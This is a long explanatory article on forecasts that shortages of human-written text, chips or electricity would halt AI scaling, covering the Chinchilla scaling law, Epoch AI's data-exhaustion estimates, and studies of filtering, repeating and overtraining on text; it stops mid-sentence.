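# Forecasts that data, electricity or chip supply would stop AI scaling, and how they fared

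## How a forecast that an input will run out is built and scored

Since about 2018, researchers, companies and analysts have predicted that the growth of artificial intelligence would run into a shortage of human-written text, computer chips, memory or electricity. Many of the predictions included a year. All of them concern scaling, which means improving AI models by training them with more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Scaling has been a main source of progress in frontier models, which are the most capable models of their time and usually among the most expensive to train.

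### What a training run consumes

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learn by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. Software cuts the text into tokens, pieces that average about 0.8 of an English word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that came next in the text gets a slightly higher probability. In later stages, together called post-training, developers teach the model to answer questions, reason at length and write code. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program makes the behavior that scored well more likely.

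AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, do the arithmetic. A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside each processor and has to deliver the parameters fast enough to keep it busy. A frontier run occupies many thousands of these chips for weeks or months, and the chips and their cooling draw electricity throughout. The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in FLOP (floating-point operations).

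### The scaling law

How much a shortage of text or chips would hurt depends on how model quality responds to each. The standard measure of quality in pretraining is the loss. To calculate it, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a model that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

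Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would still have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers estimate from the experiments.

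The first published constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from one of the paper's charts and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their own fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.35, B = 2,085 and β = 0.37. For Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens), the formula then gives a loss of about 1.97. Limited size accounts for roughly 0.08 of that and limited text for roughly another 0.08. If the text stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens while the model grew without end, the loss would fall only to about 1.89. A shortage of one input can therefore matter even when the others are plentiful.

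Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about C = 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a bigger model only by using less text. Compute-optimal training is the split between model size and text that yields the best model for that budget. In the 2022 results, it comes to about 20 tokens per parameter. The faulty fit had implied about 70, which conflicted with the paper's other two methods and with Chinchilla itself; Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit and got about 20. In a direct test, Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an older model with four times the parameters and about a fifth of the text, and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark of 57 subjects.

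With 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6ND becomes D = √(20C/6), so a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues used this equation to project demand in *Will we run out of data?*, a 2022 paper from the research institute Epoch AI, revised in 2024. Much of the worry about text dates from when Hoffmann and colleagues corrected an earlier scaling law, from 2020. They report that under the earlier law, a tenfold increase in compute required 1.8 times as much text, compared with about 3.2 times under their own rule.

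Developers can depart from the recipe in two ways that change the calculation. First, they can train on the same text several times. Hoffmann and colleagues kept every run below one epoch (one full pass through the training data), so their law describes only fresh text. Second, they can overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal so that it is cheaper to run afterwards. A model overtrained by a factor of five gets 100 tokens per parameter, and at equal compute it needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text as a compute-optimal one.

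### The arithmetic of an exhaustion date

Nearly all of these forecasts share one skeleton. There is a supply S and a present demand D₀, and demand grows g-fold each year. After t years demand is D₀ × g^t, and it meets the supply when

t = log(S/D₀) / log(g)

If the supply of a hypothetical input is 100 times present use and demand triples every year, the input runs out in log(100)/log(3), or about 4.2 years. If the supply turns out to be twice as large, it lasts only log(2)/log(3), or about 0.6 years, longer. The table gives the years to exhaustion for other values.

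| Supply as a multiple of present use | Demand doubles yearly | Demand triples yearly | Demand quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

A tenfold error in the supply estimate moves the forecast date by about two years in the middle column. Even the difference between doubling and tripling each year moves it by more than that in the top row. The growth rate is also hard to estimate precisely. Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to the training-set sizes of about 80 language models from papers published between 2010 and 2024 and found growth of 2.4-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 3.0. For a supply of 100 times present use, that interval alone spreads the date from 4.2 to 7.4 years away.

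A second problem is that D₀ × g^t assumes no other input becomes the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits the pace of scaling at a given time. Demand for text grows because compute grows, so if chips or power become scarce first, developers need less text and the stock lasts longer. Villalobos and colleagues allowed for this by giving half the weight to the historical trend and half to a projection of compute in which growth slows after about 2030. A forecast about one input always depends partly on assumptions about the others.

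### Stocks and flows

"Running out" means different things for text and for electricity. Training on text does not use it up, so any number of developers can train on the same web page. When forecasters say that text runs out, they mean that the largest training set has become as large as the effective stock, which is the amount of usable text after they remove the low-quality part and count useful repetition. The next model can train on all of that text again, but not on much more.

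Chips and electricity are produced at a yearly rate. Chips also last for several years, so even constant factory output would keep adding to the number in use. Output usually grows too. If supply grows h-fold a year, the formula becomes t = log(S/D₀)/log(g/h), which is very sensitive to the gap between the growth rates of demand and supply. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If demand starts at a tenth of supply and triples every year, it reaches the limit in 2.1 years when supply is fixed and in 12.6 years when supply grows 2.5-fold a year. If supply also triples every year, demand never reaches the limit.

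Reaching the limit of a flow has milder consequences than the word "exhaustion" suggests. For example, use of the input might grow 2.5-fold when it would otherwise have tripled. This can be costly for the companies involved and push prices up a great deal, but the largest training runs still get larger every year.

### What "halt" can mean

Claims that AI is about to hit a wall tend to run together three different events:

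- full use: the input is used to the limit of its supply;
- slower scaling: the compute, data or size of the largest training runs grows less quickly than before;
- stalled capability: new models stop being able to do more than old ones.

An input can run out without scaling coming to a stop. In a summary of their revised paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) wrote that training on all public human text would not necessarily halt capability gains completely, since developers could keep enlarging their models without enlarging the dataset, at least for a while. Scaling can also slow without capability stalling. Growth in chip sales has slowed from its 2023 surge, yet Epoch AI found strong evidence on three of four capability measures that progress has sped up since 2023. Epoch AI linked this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and whose scores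 have risen two to three times as fast as those of other models.

OpenAI's records show that a model's capability can improve a lot while its pretraining loss barely changes. Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November by the company's chief scientist, gives the pretraining losses of its models since 2022. The losses are for a sample of OpenAI's code, so they can't be compared with the 1.97 above. Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concluded that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that their capability scores were 127 and 149. Someone who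 looked only at the loss in late 2025 could reasonably have announced that pretraining had stalled, but would have been badly wrong about what the models could do.

They would soon have been wrong about pretraining too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The test sample is small, however, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published the curve for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and it falls as well. Neither company's curve shows how much of the gain came from scale. Raschka wished OpenAI's plot had training compute on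 the horizontal axis, which would be needed to separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress would continue if pretraining stopped improving. Ivanov compared models whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose about half as fast as the trend for the best open models, with an interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models, or would hold if post-training were the only way left to improve models.

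The clearest evidence that AI capability had not stalled by late 2026 comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes his statement that he found it "working with Claude", the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed the proof after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

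### Scoring a forecast

Scoring a forecast fairly requires knowing what the forecaster predicted, by when and on what conditions, and which of the three events (full use, slower scaling, stalled capability) then took place. This applies to forecasts about text and about power-grid transformers alike. The score should be based on the forecaster's own prediction. Careful estimates of full use often became headlines about the end of AI progress, and a wrong headline is not evidence against the estimate.

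A forecast date should be read together with its range. Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when public human text would be fully used, so in December 2026 it is too early to call that forecast right or wrong.

The hardest part of scoring these forecasts is dealing with their conditions. Most forecasts of this kind hold only "if current trends continue", and trends often change. In the earlier invented example, supply is 100 times present use, and the forecaster expected demand to triple each year. If demand only doubles each year, after five years it is 32 times its old level and the input has not run out. If demand grew more slowly because developers found a way to need less of the input, the forecast failed because it left out substitution. If the input became too expensive for them to triple their use, the forecaster identified a real shortage but got its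 form wrong. Both cases look the same on a chart of the quantity used, so telling them apart takes evidence about prices, waiting times and what developers did instead.

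## Forecasts that human-written text would run out

The worry about text began with the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in March 2022, which implied that developers had trained the largest models of the time on far too little text. Later that year, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *Chinchilla's wild implications* that training data would soon become the bottleneck for large language models. As Villalobos and colleagues summarise the argument, the high-quality text then available would support a compute-optimal model at most 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. Such a model would have about 112 billion parameters and, at 20 tokens per parameter, would need some 2.2 trillion tokens. Developers could still build larger models, but these would have too little training text, as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher did.

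The case that a shortage of text would limit AI looked stronger in 2022 than it does now. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first gave, Chinchilla's limited size added about 0.08 to its loss and its limited text about 0.16, so text seemed twice as large a problem. The corrected fit puts both at about 0.08, so more text would still help, but no more than a bigger model would.

### The October 2022 forecast

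Nostalgebraist had argued in a post that the shortage would come soon. Villalobos and colleagues, who credit the post as background, tried to estimate when. They distinguished high-quality text, the kind developers commonly train on, from the much larger total, which they called low-quality.

The researchers had no direct count of the high-quality stock, so they estimated three parts of it and scaled up. From the archives of GitHub and Software Heritage, two large collections of program code, they got between 320 billion and 4.2 trillion words of code. Up to 170 million scientific papers, at about 6,000 words each, gave 600 billion to 1 trillion words. Digitized books gave 620 billion to 1.8 trillion. The three parts sum to between 1.5 and 7 trillion words. Books, papers and code made up 30% to 50% of the high-quality data in the training sets of the time, so the whole stock should be between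 3 and 23 trillion words. The published estimate was 9 trillion, with an interval from 4.6 to 17 trillion. The researchers knew that some of the inputs were rough, and the appendix includes the remark "But I don't trust this estimate" next to a figure for the number of books published each year.

On the demand side, the largest training set had about 2 trillion words, and training sets were doubling every 15.8 months (about 1.7-fold growth a year). Growing from 2 trillion to 9 trillion words takes 2.2 doublings, or 34 months, which gives a date of August 2025 when counted from October 2022. Villalobos and colleagues used probability distributions instead of single values and got an earlier median of mid-2024. The two estimates differ by about a year, and a forecast of this kind should not be expected to be more precise than that.

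They also made a second projection, because the past growth of training sets had depended on an abnormally fast rise in compute that might not last. They projected compute, then calculated how much text a compute-optimal developer would want each year. The table shows the median exhaustion dates from both methods, with 90% intervals.

| Stock | Training sets keep their past growth | Training sets follow projected compute |
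|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032 to 2049.8) |

The choice of method hardly changes the forecast date for high-quality text, because the stock was only a few times larger than the biggest training set. The dates for low-quality text are much less certain. One method for estimating that stock put the indexed web (the pages that search engines list) at anywhere between 10 trillion and 1,000 trillion words. At 1.7-fold growth a year, that hundredfold range makes the date uncertain by almost nine years. The researchers were even less confident about images, and advised readers to treat their estimates of the image stock as lower bounds.

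The forecast's dates varied from one statement to another. High-quality text would run out "by 2026" in the paper's conclusion, "between 2023 and 2027" elsewhere in the paper, and "before 2026" in a summary the team published in November. In 2024 the same researchers described their old forecast as one for 2024. For low-quality text, the paper's conclusion has 2030 to 2040 and the November summary has 2030 to 2050. None of these contradicts the table, since 2024 is the middle of the distribution for high-quality text and 2026 is just past its upper end. But the difference between "by 2024" and "before 2026" is considerable when scoring the forecast.

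The team was most open about the forecast's weaknesses in its November summary, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022). They wrote that all their conclusions relied on the "unrealistic assumptions" that trends in data use and production would continue and that nobody would find major ways to need less data. They expected such innovations because data had never been scarce, so researchers had had little reason to use it efficiently, and easy gains probably remained. One possibility they mentioned was training software to pick out good text from low-quality sources.

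They also estimated a roughly 20% chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. This was a considered guess based on a poll of some of Epoch AI's staff, not an output of the model. Although they expected high-quality text to run out within about three years, they thought a significant slowdown was unlikely even over eighteen years.

### The 2024 revision

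By June 2024 the largest training sets had reached around 10 trillion tokens, or 8 trillion words, close to the 2022 estimate of 9 trillion words for the entire stock. Demand had grown about as fast as forecast, if anything somewhat faster, but developers were not running out of text. The estimate of the stock was wrong, and Villalobos and colleagues rebuilt it.

This time they started from the web as a whole. They estimated that Google's index contains about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, the average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. That works out to roughly 440 trillion tokens. The published median is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It differs from the simple calculation because the researchers gave each input a skewed probability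 distribution and ran a simulation.

Much of that text is of little use for training, but some of the rest can usefully be repeated. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from other groups' filtering experiments that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly harming a model. They inferred from experiments on repetition that training on the same text several times could have the same effect as having up to five times as much text. Those experiments allowed for a gain of up to fifteen times, but only with an impractical number of passes. If 20% of the text is usable and repetition gives a threefold gain, which are both middling values, 510 trillion tokens become 306 trillion. The published estimate of the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

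A separate estimate, made as a check, used the number of internet users and the amount each one writes. It came to between 180 and 500 trillion tokens uploaded in 2024, and about 3,100 trillion in total. That total includes pages that search engines cannot reach, so it is an upper bound for the indexed web. Common Crawl, with about 130 trillion tokens, gives a lower bound. The estimate of 510 trillion for the indexed web falls between the two, as it should.

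The date follows from the formula for exhaustion dates. The web grows by somewhere between 0% and 10% a year, so the researchers expected an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens by the time demand caught up with it. A training set of 10 trillion tokens that grows 2.4-fold a year reaches that size in

log(400/10)/log(2.4) ≈ 4.2 years,

which is 2028, the published median. The 80% interval is 2026 to 2032. A compute-optimal model trained on all of this text would need about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, and the equation D = √(20C/6) confirms it: that much compute calls for 408 trillion tokens.

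The new estimate of the stock was roughly thirty times the old one, which had been about 10 trillion tokens. Most of the increase came from two findings. Carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be at least as good for training as books and papers, which made the high-quality stock about five times larger, and training on the same text more than once added a further factor of two to five. Yet the median date moved by only about four years, from 2024 to 2028, because demand grows exponentially. At 2.4-fold a year, it grows thirtyfold in 3.9 years. At the 2022 paper's slower growth rate, that would have taken about six and a half years, so the higher growth estimate cancelled part of the delay gained from finding more text.

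For the same reason, it was hard to refute the forecast by pointing to an overlooked collection of text. Even the private messages and closed platforms considered in the paper would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half.

### How the date depends on the way developers train

The 2028 date assumes compute-optimal training, which developers had already moved away from. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, its 2024 open model, by a factor of ten. In a simple model of revenues and costs, Villalobos and colleagues found that overtraining by up to a factor of 100 could maximize profit.

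They calculated that the stock would be fully used by 2027 if developers overtrained by a factor of five, and by 2025 at a factor of 100. Both dates follow from the square-root rule for overtraining and demand that grows 2.4-fold a year. Overtraining by a factor of five takes 2.2 times as much text, which brings the date forward by about 0.9 years. A factor of 100 takes ten times as much, which brings it forward by 2.6 years. A business decision about model size therefore moves the date almost as far as the thirtyfold correction to the stock did, but in the opposite direction.

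Developers can also undertrain, enlarging the model while keeping the training set the same. The team calculated that this could add the equivalent of up to two orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before the gains level off.

The scaling law shows where this limit comes from. With the corrected constants, a compute-optimal model with 15 trillion parameters, trained on 300 trillion tokens, has a loss about 0.021 above that of an ideal predictor. Limited text accounts for 0.009 of that gap, which adding parameters cannot remove. With unlimited text, a developer could reduce the whole gap to 0.009 by using about a hundred times the compute and increasing parameters and text in the usual proportions. An infinitely large model trained on the original 300 trillion tokens would therefore match this larger compute-optimal model. Nobody can build an infinitely large model, so the practical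 gain from adding parameters alone is smaller. A very large model would also be expensive to use, because users would have to pay to run all its parameters.

### What the forecasters expected, and what the press reported

In the introduction to the 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues argue that public human text "cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade". In the conclusion, they think it likely that developers will overcome the bottleneck through synthetic data (text that AI models write), learning from other kinds of data, and methods that need less data. The two claims are consistent because the first is about one input and the second is about scaling as a whole. They were also optimistic because AI companies were spending far more on compute than on data, and would shift money towards data if it became the scarcer of the two.

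In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance that scaling would stagnate because of insufficient data, according to Villalobos and colleagues. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that year, he said that running out of data was one practical problem that could stop progress, but that he did not expect it to happen.

News coverage seldom included the probabilities. A columnist at The Information, a technology news site, took the 2022 forecast from Stanford University's annual AI Index report and wrote that high-quality language data would probably run out "sometime this year", and that language models might then "hit a quality wall". The quality wall was the columnist's inference. The 2022 paper allowed for a possible slowdown, and its authors put the odds of a significant one at one in five, over a much longer period. The columnist added that there was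 evidence that things were not so bad.

When the revision came out, the Associated Press article *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out* (O'Brien, 2024) reported that human-written text could run out "as early as 2026", the earliest date in the forecast. The article also gave the full range of 2026 to 2032 and quoted a computer scientist, Nicolas Papernot, who doubted that developers needed ever larger models. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers behind the forecast, added to the drama by warning of "a serious bottleneck" and comparing the situation to a "literal gold rush" that depletes a finite resource. The comparison is poor because training on text, unlike mining, does not use it up. The forecast was that training sets would stop growing so fast, but a reader of the article could easily think that the text would be gone in some year.

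### The training sets that companies have disclosed

Testing these forecasts requires knowing how much text developers have since used to train their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their training sets, but several companies that release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give a token count in each model's technical report or announcement.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training tokens |
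|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | April 2026 | more than 32 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | about 15 trillion, on top of those for Kimi K2 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | about 36 trillion |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | more than 30 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion |
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | about 15 trillion |

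These counts overstate the amount of distinct human text. Meta's figure for Llama 4 and part of Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5 include images and video, and Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write some of the text for Qwen3. If a developer trains a model on the same page twice, that page's tokens can also count twice.

The 2022 forecast put the stock of high-quality text at 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens. Llama 3's training set passed that size in the spring of 2024, a few months before the forecast's median date. The forecast was very good on the size of training sets but wrong that high-quality text would be fully used. A year after Llama 3, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more than three times the estimated stock. Developers had learned to get good text out of ordinary web pages, a possibility that the researchers had named in advance but left out of their calculation.

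The 2024 forecast is harder to judge. If the largest training set had 10 trillion tokens in June 2024 and grew 2.4-fold a year, it should have had about 21 trillion in April 2025 and 50 trillion in April 2026. Alibaba's and Meta's training sets were well above that path in 2025. DeepSeek's was below it in 2026, at about the size of the sets from a year before. From the table alone, this could be an early sign that usable text is getting harder to find, but it could just as well reflect a shortage of chips, since the Chinese developers have less compute than their American rivals and need less text as a result.

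None of the training sets in the table is larger than about an eighth of the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens. So none of these developers had come close to using the full stock by the end of 2025, the year it was forecast to run out if models were overtrained by a factor of 100.

The leading closed companies may have gone much further. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained. That would mean 2,000 tokens per parameter, at which a model with 150 billion parameters would use the whole 300 trillion. They also write that a modern training run uses hundreds of trillions of tokens. They don't say where either figure comes from, and those tokens would presumably include a good deal of synthetic text. If they are right, though, at least one company may already have trained on as many tokens as the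 effective stock contains, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Token counts for the closed models are not available, but a shortage of text should make pretraining loss stop falling or fall more slowly. Benchmark scores are no use for detecting a shortage, because reinforcement learning can raise them even when pretraining is not improving. Kaplan points out that the loss measures only the raw pretrained model, so it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

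OpenAI published such a record in November 2026. Pachocki argued that companies should track how well their models predict, because most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. The record covers 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, tested on a sample of code that OpenAI had kept out of training. The loss began to fall seven times as fast, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of the evaluation organisation METR date this change to February 2026, leaving OpenAI's newest internal model out of the calculation. A dispute had begun in late 2024 over whether bigger pretraining runs still brought worthwhile gains. Raschka, who said repeatedly in 2025 that pretraining was not plateauing, takes the record as confirmation.

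The loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, at the end of 2025, much as one would expect if OpenAI had run short of text. But the two years after the 2024 forecast ended in the fastest improvement on record, when a shortage of text should have made each further gain harder. If a lack of text did cause the flat stretch, OpenAI found a way around it within about three years.

In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers another explanation for the flat stretch, one that has nothing to do with data. According to gw, it is common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. In gw's account, the company solved the problem in the spring of 2026, and a new model combined two years of accumulated research. OpenAI also had much more compute by then than it had been using, so it could enlarge its runs several times in quick succession.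 The steep part of the curve would then be a one-time catch-up. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

The flat stretch may also be partly an artefact. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the record does not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary. If it cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, and the average loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. An uncorrected change could hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it would not explain the fall in 2026.

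The choice of test material is a bigger limitation for the forecasts about text. OpenAI measured the loss on code, and in 2024 Villalobos and colleagues named mathematics and coding as the areas where synthetic data had reliably improved models. A company could run short of human prose and still make rapid progress on code. The record also omits the size of the training sets. It is good evidence against the claim that pretraining had reached a permanent limit by 2025, but it does not show how much human text OpenAI has used or how much is left.

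Patel and Han's experiments bear more directly on the role of data, though at a tiny scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models on combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP per run, improvements in the text reduced the compute needed for a given performance 12-fold, and improvements in model design and training reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent.

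At the compute-optimal ratio, a run of that size uses about 6 billion tokens, fewer than the 9 billion in the 2019 collection, so the improvement must have come mainly from better text rather than more text. The 2022 and 2024 forecasts count tokens above a quality threshold and cannot account for developers getting better at choosing text from a stock of the same size.

Patel and Han are cautious about applying this to frontier models. A large model has capacity to spare and may do better with a big, mixed collection than with a small, carefully chosen one, since strict selection leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it dozens of times. They also think the gains could end, because people are not producing another internet's worth of text and better selection can improve a fixed body of text only so far. If synthetic data turns out to add little, they expect the main source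 of progress in pretraining to stall. They have no particular reason to think synthetic data will add little, and they did not test it.

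## Repeating, filtering and overtraining on the same text

The larger 2024 estimate of the stock of text depends mainly on filtering web pages and training on the same text more than once. The evidence for filtering includes at least one very large training run, but the evidence for repetition comes from much smaller models. The results of the most recent experiments conflict on how repetition works in large models.

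### Filtering the web

Before 2023, most developers mixed web pages with curated sources such as books and technical papers, believing that good models needed the curated text. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo and colleagues (2023) tested whether web text alone was enough. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 27 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion, close to the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. They trained some models on The Pile, the most popular public collection of curated text, some on older web collections, and the rest on their own web text at three stages: raw, filtered, and filtered with duplicates removed.

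Filtering and deduplication each improved the models significantly. Models trained on the finished web text alone performed as well as those trained on the curated collections. They also matched OpenAI's GPT-3 series, which earlier open models had consistently failed to do. The team then relied on this result in a much larger project, with a training set of 3.5 trillion tokens that was 84% web text, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023).

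*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) tested two filters on 178 billion tokens of C4, a web collection that was already fairly clean. The first kept the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best. Training a 4.2-billion-parameter model on almost two passes through that quarter improved its average score on 19 language tasks. The second filter removed overlapping passages and left only 21 billion tokens. Training on four passes through those tokens did not help. The paper recommended reserving filters for noisy data.

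A strict filter also leaves so little text that the model soon has to repeat it. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. They scored the pages of a large web collection for quality, took the best 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% as the scarce part of the training set, and filled the rest with ordinary pages. The best 1% came to 26 million tokens. The best 5% gave the lowest loss up to about 5 billion tokens of training, and the best 10% did after that. By 30 billion tokens, the best 10% had reached a loss of 2.33, against 2.80 for the best 1%.

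These models were small, with at most 805 million parameters. Still, the result complicates Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the effective stock, which assumes that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is usable. If the best threshold loosens as training runs grow, the usable share depends partly on the size of the run, and a developer short of text can get more by accepting slightly worse pages.

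### What another pass is worth

Before 2023, developers trained most large language models on each page only once, and some researchers advised against repeating text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters, with up to 1,500 passes through the same data. They trained one 8.7-billion-parameter model once on 178 billion distinct tokens and another of the same size four times on 44 billion. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

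To generalize from such runs, they assumed that a model learns a fixed fraction of the information in a token each time it sees it. Each repetition is then worth a constant fraction of the one before. Adding up the repetitions gives a geometric series, which they approximated by

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repetitions, which is one less than the number of epochs. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect. R\* is a constant that sets how quickly repetitions lose their value, and a fit to 182 runs gave 15.39. For four epochs, R is 3 and

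D′ = U × [1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39))] ≈ 3.73U.

For 40 epochs, R is 39 and the same calculation gives 15.2U. The table adds a few other values.

| Epochs | Worth in fresh passes | Value of the last pass, compared with a fresh one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.73 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 39% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 8% |
| 100 | 16.4 | 0.2% |

Training for four epochs is therefore almost as good as training on four times as much fresh text, while 40 epochs take 40 times the compute of one and are only as useful as one epoch on about 15 times as much fresh text. However often a developer repeats the text, it is never worth more than 16.4 times as much fresh text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw returns fall sharply after about 16 epochs. Sedova and colleagues summarize the finding as meaningful gains up to about 16 epochs and none after 40.

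Villalobos and colleagues used only the part of this curve where repeating text takes little more compute than using fresh text. By the formula, their upper value of a fivefold gain takes 5.6 epochs, or about 12% more compute than training on five times as much fresh text.

The formula's one serious flaw is that it allows extra passes to become useless but never harmful. In the experiments, extra passes sometimes made models worse partway through training, including some models trained for 44 epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues removed most of these runs before fitting the constant, and expected better settings to prevent the damage.

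### Preventing the damage

The damage comes from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied overfitting with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With standard settings, too many passes through the text raised the loss of a model with 300 million parameters. Making the model bigger did not solve the problem, since one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

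Greatly increasing weight decay, a common technique, helped most. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to retain details that the text does not keep reinforcing. Developers usually set it to 0.1, often by copying an older recipe, but the best value for the largest models was 3.2, about thirty times higher. With weight decay tuned, the loss kept falling as models grew to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times more than compute-optimal training would prescribe for so little text.

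Kim and colleagues then trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Together, three such models with 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The researchers estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match all the methods combined. This estimate is for infinitely many, infinitely large models, and they extrapolated it from small ones. Running many models at once takes a lot of computation, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate eight kept 83% of the gain from combining them.

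Entrants in a public contest called slowrun have since worked on the same problem. They all train on the same 100 million tokens with essentially unlimited compute, and the lowest loss on new text wins (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*). A data-efficient baseline in *q0* (2026) already matched ordinary training on a billion tokens, a tenfold saving in data. But a small reduction in loss counts as a large saving in data, so such multiples sound larger than the improvements behind them. On the contest's reference curve, going from 1 billion to 1.4 billion tokens lowers the loss by only 0.08.

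Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the harm into a formula. They treat repeated tokens as if they were fresh, then add a penalty for overfitting to the predicted loss. In its simplest form the penalty is

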